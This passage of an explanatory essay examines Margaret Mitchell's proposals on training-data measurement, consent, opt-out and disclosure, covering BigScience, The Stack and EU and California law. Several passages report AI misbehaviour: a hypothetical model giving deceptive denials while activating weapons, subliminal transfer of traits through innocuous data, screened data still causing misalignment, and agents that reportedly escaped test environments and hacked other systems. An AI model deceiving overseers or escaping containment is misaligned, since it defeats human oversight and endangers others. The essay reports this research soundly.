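Mitchell and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They warn that numbers can give subjective judgements an "undeserved veneer of objectivity", and, citing Jacobs and Wallach, they ask people to publish a measurement together with its definition and every assumption behind it. This advice is good but incomplete, because Jacobs and Wallach also require people to test their assumptions. The developers of the health software could have stated openly that they were using cost to stand for need, but that would not have helped Black patients until someone tested the assumption.

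Despite their differences with "Measuring Data", Zhao and colleagues recommend its measures as one way to test a claim of diversity, and they want dataset creators to repeat the calculation with several embeddings. If a dataset looks more varied than its rivals with every embedding, its creators have a much stronger case than a single score could give them.

Better software has made such comparisons easier. In 2024, Díaz and colleagues pointed to Google's Know Your Data and to WIMBD, an open-source platform for analysing large text datasets. *emb-diversity*, released in July 2026, calculates several embedding-based measures of diversity. Its developers tested it on samples of 1,000 short texts, starting with only news and then replacing some of it with other kinds of text, such as scientific abstracts and material from GitHub. The Vendi score rose at every step, as a valid measure of diversity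 should. The test was easy, though, because almost any embedding would detect the differences between news and GitHub material.

Researchers have been slower to agree on definitions of diversity. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), which describes the five families in its review of earlier work, notes that papers on diversity do not always make clear which definition they use.

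### Predicting behaviour from data

In her 2024 Senate testimony, Mitchell said that there was no mature science of how training data affects a model's behaviour, and proposed building one through controlled experiments. Researchers would change the data in a known way, train a model on it, see how its behaviour changed, and repeat the experiment with larger models. Eventually they could make well-informed predictions about models before training them.

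Mitchell thinks this would help with extreme dangers as well as everyday ones. She gives the example of a model that activates weapons while producing deceptive denials, and argues that this is most likely if the training data contains similar content. She therefore thinks that people who worry about discrimination today and people who worry about human extinction need largely the same solutions.

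Few people dispute that a model can learn what is in its data, but for safety it matters more whether a model will lack an ability if developers remove the relevant material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biological knowledge related to weapons, using harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). The models had the same design and amount of training, but some learned from filtered data.

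The filter was itself a simple data measurement. Software counted terms from a list of specialist biological vocabulary and flagged every document with at least two. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final stage. But counting terms measures danger rather loosely. When a gentler version used a second program to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, that program classified almost half of them as acceptable, and the share removed from that stage fell to 4.96%.

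Even so, the filtered models knew little about the target subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtering remained effective, lasting more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. It took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

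This is close to the experiment Mitchell asked for, and the result is what she would have predicted. Its main limit is that the filtered models could still use the missing facts when a prompt or search tool supplied them. A measurement of training data covers only what a model learned from that data, and many systems now look things up. The models were also small, and a larger one might infer more of the missing information from related subjects.

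O'Brien and colleagues compared models that had seen certain material with models that mostly had not, so a developer could not use their results to calculate, from an nPMI of 0.35, how often a model will describe women as smiling. Researchers could test this directly, because the same formula works on a model's output. They could train models on captions with different scores, have each model write 10,000 captions, and compare the scores of the training captions with those of the generated ones.

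The evidence hardest to reconcile with Mitchell's claim is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told one model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. Although the numbers contained no mention of cats, the second model sometimes acquired the obsession and could answer a question with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a smaller open model.

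None of the five families would be likely to reveal this to a developer. The nPMI between "cat" and anything else cannot be calculated, because "cat" never appears in the dataset. A dataset card stating which model produced the numbers, and under what instructions, would be more useful, because it would at least give the developer a reason to be suspicious.

The extent of the problem is uncertain. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that reduces computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original model unchanged. If so, the finding may have little bearing on pre-training, where O'Brien and colleagues applied their filter. But the evidence for this explanation comes from open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Another result also suggests that inspecting data is not enough. In October 2026,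 Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Mitchell said only that dangerous behaviour was "most likely" when the data contained something similar, so these exceptions do not refute her, but they weaken the argument that present harms and existential risk have largely the same solutions. Measuring and filtering data looks promising against dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, because developers can search for the subject. It is much less reassuring against a disposition to deceive, because the cat experiment suggests that a model can pick up a disposition from data in which nobody would think to look for it.

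## Consent, removal and disclosure of training data, 2021 to 2026

When Mitchell described her five-year goal to Tech Brew in October 2021, she said that people could not refuse when a developer trained a model on their text. She wanted them to be able to contest how datasets and models represented them. She thought researchers would first have to work out how to find the data a person objects to and how to remove it from a model already trained on it. She also hoped people would come to see data as belonging to whoever created it, not whoever found it.

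### The BigScience plan for governing data

BigScience, where Mitchell had just taken charge of data governance, was a year-long collaboration of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries. It built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that works in dozens of languages. The governance group published its plan as *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite and colleagues, 2022), with Mitchell as last author. The plan rests on eight values:

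| Value | What it means in the plan |
|---|---|
| Inclusion, representation and non-discrimination | Everyone has equal access to cultural resources and can use language technology without prejudice |
| Autonomy, consent and contestation | People and communities can meaningfully control whether public resources include their language data |
| Privacy | People control who sees information that identifies them |
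| Just rewards | People share in the money and other benefits that come from their data |
| Licensing and attribution | People have legal control over their data and their work |
| Local knowledge | Local values take precedence in local decisions |
| Participation | The people involved can revise the values as their needs change |
| Beneficence | All the other values are subject to a "do no harm" rule |

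The group drew up its first list by reading BigScience's working documents. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia had warned that completely open data could let outsiders exploit their communities, which is one reason the list includes "just rewards". The group added local knowledge and participation because one set of researchers writing a list would tend to favour their own interests.

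Jernite and colleagues then divide the work among six kinds of actor:

- **Rights-holders** are the people and organisations with legal rights over the data.
- **Providers**, such as newspapers and archives, bring data into the system.
- **Hosts** store the data and control access to it.
- **Modelers** train models on it.
- **Helpers** are lawyers and advocacy groups.
- The **Data Stewardship Organization** is where representatives of all the others meet. It offers a standard licence to providers who cannot afford to write one, and helps hosts decide which removal requests are legitimate.

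Suppose a woman in Lisbon discovers that a host has received her blog post about her illness from an archive, and asks the host to remove it. The plan calls for hosts in many countries, so ideally hers is in Portugal and subject to the same law as she is. The host checks her request against criteria developed with the Stewardship Organization and deletes the post. Its contracts forbid modelers to pass the data on and may require them to fetch a fresh copy after a fixed time, which would remove the post from their copies too, but not change models already trained on it.

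Consent and removal work only if the host knows who has the data, because deleting something from the original dataset does not delete it from copies people have downloaded. Jernite and colleagues therefore conclude that public repositories can hardly provide consent and contestation, and one of their two examples is the repository run by Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer. However, restricting copies and removing data both make it harder for researchers to check each other's results, which requires them to use the same data. Jernite and colleagues acknowledge this conflict in their plan but do not resolve it.

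Some of the rights were not new. Jernite and colleagues note that the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, may already require consent that people can withdraw and a right to have their personal data deleted. But the woman in Lisbon lacked a practical way to discover that a dataset contained her post, and somebody obliged to act on her request.

### What BigScience did with its own data

BigScience applied part of the plan to ROOTS, the dataset behind BLOOM. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, assembled from 498 datasets. Participants selected and documented the sources of 62% of the text. The remaining 38% came from OSCAR, a collection of text scraped from the web.

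The team included OSCAR partly because it was about a third short of the data it needed to make the best use of its computing budget. Earlier models had also relied on web text, so leaving it out would have made BLOOM difficult to compare with them. The project had made consent one of its values, but the team admits that it was "next to impossible" to identify the people who wrote the pages and ask for their consent. For more than a third of ROOTS, the team put performance and comparability ahead of consent.

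Mitchell is one of many authors, and her listed contribution is narrower than her governance title suggests. She and Sasha Luccioni led the final effort to remove personal information by searching for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and social media handles. This method can find an email address by its @ sign, but it would not detect that a blog post describes the writer's illness. Laurençon and colleagues call the result far from exhaustive. Mitchell later told the Senate that even the best methods of this kind do not work well, partly because software confuses identifying numbers with dates and page numbers.

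Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) better addressed Mitchell's question about finding data by building a search engine for the whole ROOTS corpus, described in *The ROOTS Search Tool*. They thank Mitchell for discussions, but she is not an author. Anyone can search for a name or an exact phrase and see passages of up to 128 words, which are too short to reconstruct the corpus from in practice. Users can also flag passages they think infringe someone's privacy or copyright.

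The follow-up on flagged passages was less impressive. Piktus and colleagues collected the flags mainly for research. They suggest that a future project could use them to honour removal requests, but give no count of removals. BigScience's governance structure, which was supposed to handle complaints from people who found their text in ROOTS, had ended with the workshop. Piktus and colleagues describe ROOTS as a partial implementation of the plan, with data custodian agreements, documentation, privacy tools and controlled access.

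### The Stack and its opt-out

The Stack, a dataset of computer code, had a working removal process. BigCode, a collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, created the dataset, and Mitchell co-authored the paper that introduced it, *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022). The team downloaded 137 million public repositories, or project folders, from GitHub and kept only code with a permissive licence, which lets others reuse it with few conditions. This left 3.1 terabytes in 30 programming languages, roughly a tenth of what they had collected for those languages.

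They excluded code under "copyleft" licences such as the GPL because programmers who use these licences had objected strongly to AI training. Copyleft licences generally require people who distribute modified versions of the code to share them on the same terms. In ROOTS, by contrast, the code taken from GitHub was only under GPL licences, which Laurençon and colleagues attributed to a bug in their software.

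Kocetkov and colleagues also tested how restricting the training data to permissively licensed code affected performance. They trained small models on Python code and gave them 164 programming problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. With near-identical files removed, the model trained on permissively licensed code solved 37%, compared with 44% for the model trained on code with any licence or none. Removing the near-identical files had raised the permissive model's score by ten points, which at this small scale made up for the smaller dataset and brought the model level with an OpenAI model of similar size.

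A licence is only a rough sign of consent, since many programmers chose their licences before code-writing models existed. BigCode therefore built a tool, "Am I in The Stack", where programmers could look up their GitHub username and ask the team to remove their code from the next version of the dataset. Anyone who downloaded the dataset had to agree to use the latest version.

Few people asked BigCode to remove their code from The Stack. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that nine had done so by the first deadline in October 2022. They owned 299 repositories, and the team removed the 138 that were in the dataset. By the time BigCode prepared the data for its StarCoder model in 2023, 44 people had asked, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023. For the second version of the dataset, on which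 Mitchell was not an author, the team removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts this at 22,066 files, fewer than one in 20,000.

The low number of opt-outs could mean that most programmers do not mind, or that many have never heard of The Stack and so cannot opt out. Hughes and colleagues consulted 50 people in interviews and workshops, and most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code. None of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But these were mainly people in North America and Europe whom the project had sought out and told about the dataset. Some of those who did opt out said that BigCode should have asked first, or that using their code without payment was unfair.

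The process also had gaps. Only the owner of a repository could remove it, so people who had contributed to someone else's project had no say. Copies of the code in other people's repositories, which open licences allow, were hard to eliminate. The licence filter was also imperfect because, as *MixtureVitae* (2025) explains, a project with a permissive licence may contain files that somebody else wrote under stricter terms.

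The second version further weakened the link with consent by including code with no licence. The owners of that code had not given even the general permission that a permissive licence implies, so their only "consent" was not opting out.

Old copies of The Stack also continued to circulate, as Jernite and colleagues had feared. *EngGPT2*, a language model described in March 2026, was trained partly on a version that reflects opt-outs only up to 9 February 2023, so code from programmers who opted out later could still be in its training data. The rule about using the latest version was sensible, but BigCode had no practical way to enforce it across tens of thousands of downloads.

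### Mitchell's requests to the Senate

An opt-out like BigCode's depends on developers who are willing to publish their data. Mitchell asked the US Senate to deal with the others, first in a statement to its forum on "high impact AI" in November 2023 and then in her testimony of September 2024, which brings her proposals together. She made four main requests about data:

- Creators should get credit and compensation, and the government should fund datasets with proper consent, licences and payment.
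- The law should require companies to document their training data in detail.
- Where companies cannot publish the details, they should disclose them to approved independent parties under a non-disclosure agreement, much as they open their books to financial auditors.
- Congress should keep funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so that it can support standards for measuring and curating data.

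The request about creators is the least developed. Mitchell says the law needs new approaches and supports technical standards for attaching ownership details to files, but does not say who should pay whom, or how much. Payment for each use would be especially hard to calculate because a model's answer may draw on millions of documents.

Developers can object that their choice of data is a trade secret. Mitchell answers that lawmakers should not let the problems of full publication distract them, because confidential disclosure avoids most of those problems. This is a good reply for regulators, but it does little to help the woman in Lisbon, because an auditor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to tell her whether her post is in the data.

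Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. BigCode paid crowd workers $39,000 to label personal information in samples of code, and estimated that the whole project took the equivalent of six full-time employees and at least as much volunteer time. A university group might struggle to find that much money and labor, but a company that trains leading models could do so easily.

Copyright is a more serious worry for developers. Kocetkov and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute over whether a model must comply with the licences of its training data or whether exceptions such as "fair use" cover the training. Until that is settled, a developer that lists its sources also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Confidentiality would not remove the risk, because Mitchell wants auditors to check compliance with licences and copyright. But the legal risk is also the best argument for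 compulsory disclosure, since the companies with the most to lose would be the least likely to disclose voluntarily.

Critics can object that disclosure changes little unless people can act on it. A writer who learns that a company used her book is no better off if she cannot have it removed, demand payment or go to court. Mitchell accepts at least part of this, since she also asks for stronger data rights and ways to seek redress, but she is much vaguer about these than about documentation. Disclosure is still necessary, because people cannot contest a use they do not know about.

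### Disclosure by December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in making disclosure compulsory. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. Under the European Commission's template, they must name the main datasets and the web domains they took the most material from. They must also keep more detailed technical documentation, which the authorities can inspect in confidence. Mitchell had recommended this combination of public and confidential disclosure to the Senate.

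Enforcement began a year later. The Next Web (August 2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, reported that the Commission could now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its first big cases may not be about training data. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was planning to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

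California's law AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether they bought or licensed any of it. Days before the law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. That objection is weaker than it would be against a requirement to publish the data in full, since the law calls only for a high-level summary.

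Neither law would help the woman in Lisbon much. She might learn from a summary that a company had collected text from the platform that hosts her blog, but not whether it had taken her post. Large publishers and record companies will find the summaries more useful, because they can recognise their own domains and catalogues and afford lawyers.

Voluntary disclosure remains limited. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose, and the average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects they were most secretive about. Some of the fall may reflect changes in the questions and in the companies assessed. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which suggests that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal if it chooses to.

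### Can developers remove data from a trained model?

Retraining the model from scratch without the data works, but it takes a lot of computation. Hughes and colleagues report that training StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, took 320,256 processor-hours, or about 26 days on a cluster of 512 processors. No developer will do that for every removal request. A developer can instead collect the requests and leave the data out of the next model, which is in effect what BigCode did.

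Machine unlearning takes less computation than retraining and adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. The developer then has to show that the information is gone from the model and not just suppressed in its outputs. O'Brien and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since safeguards added after training were much easier to undo than the effects of filtering the training data. In 2023, Hughes and colleagues called removing data from a trained model an open technical challenge, and people who request it still cannot count on getting it.

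Mitchell's five-year period ended in October 2026, and her goal has been met in only a few places. Finding a person's data was the easier of her two problems. Software can search 1.6 terabytes of text for a name, but people can't search the data behind most commercial models because it isn't public. Programmers could also have their code removed from later versions of The Stack. But the second version included unlicensed code, which shows that the idea that data belongs to whoever finds it persists.

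Regular retraining could make the remaining problem less severe for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can withdraw the old model when the new one is ready. But nobody can recall the downloaded copies of models such as BLOOM and StarCoder.
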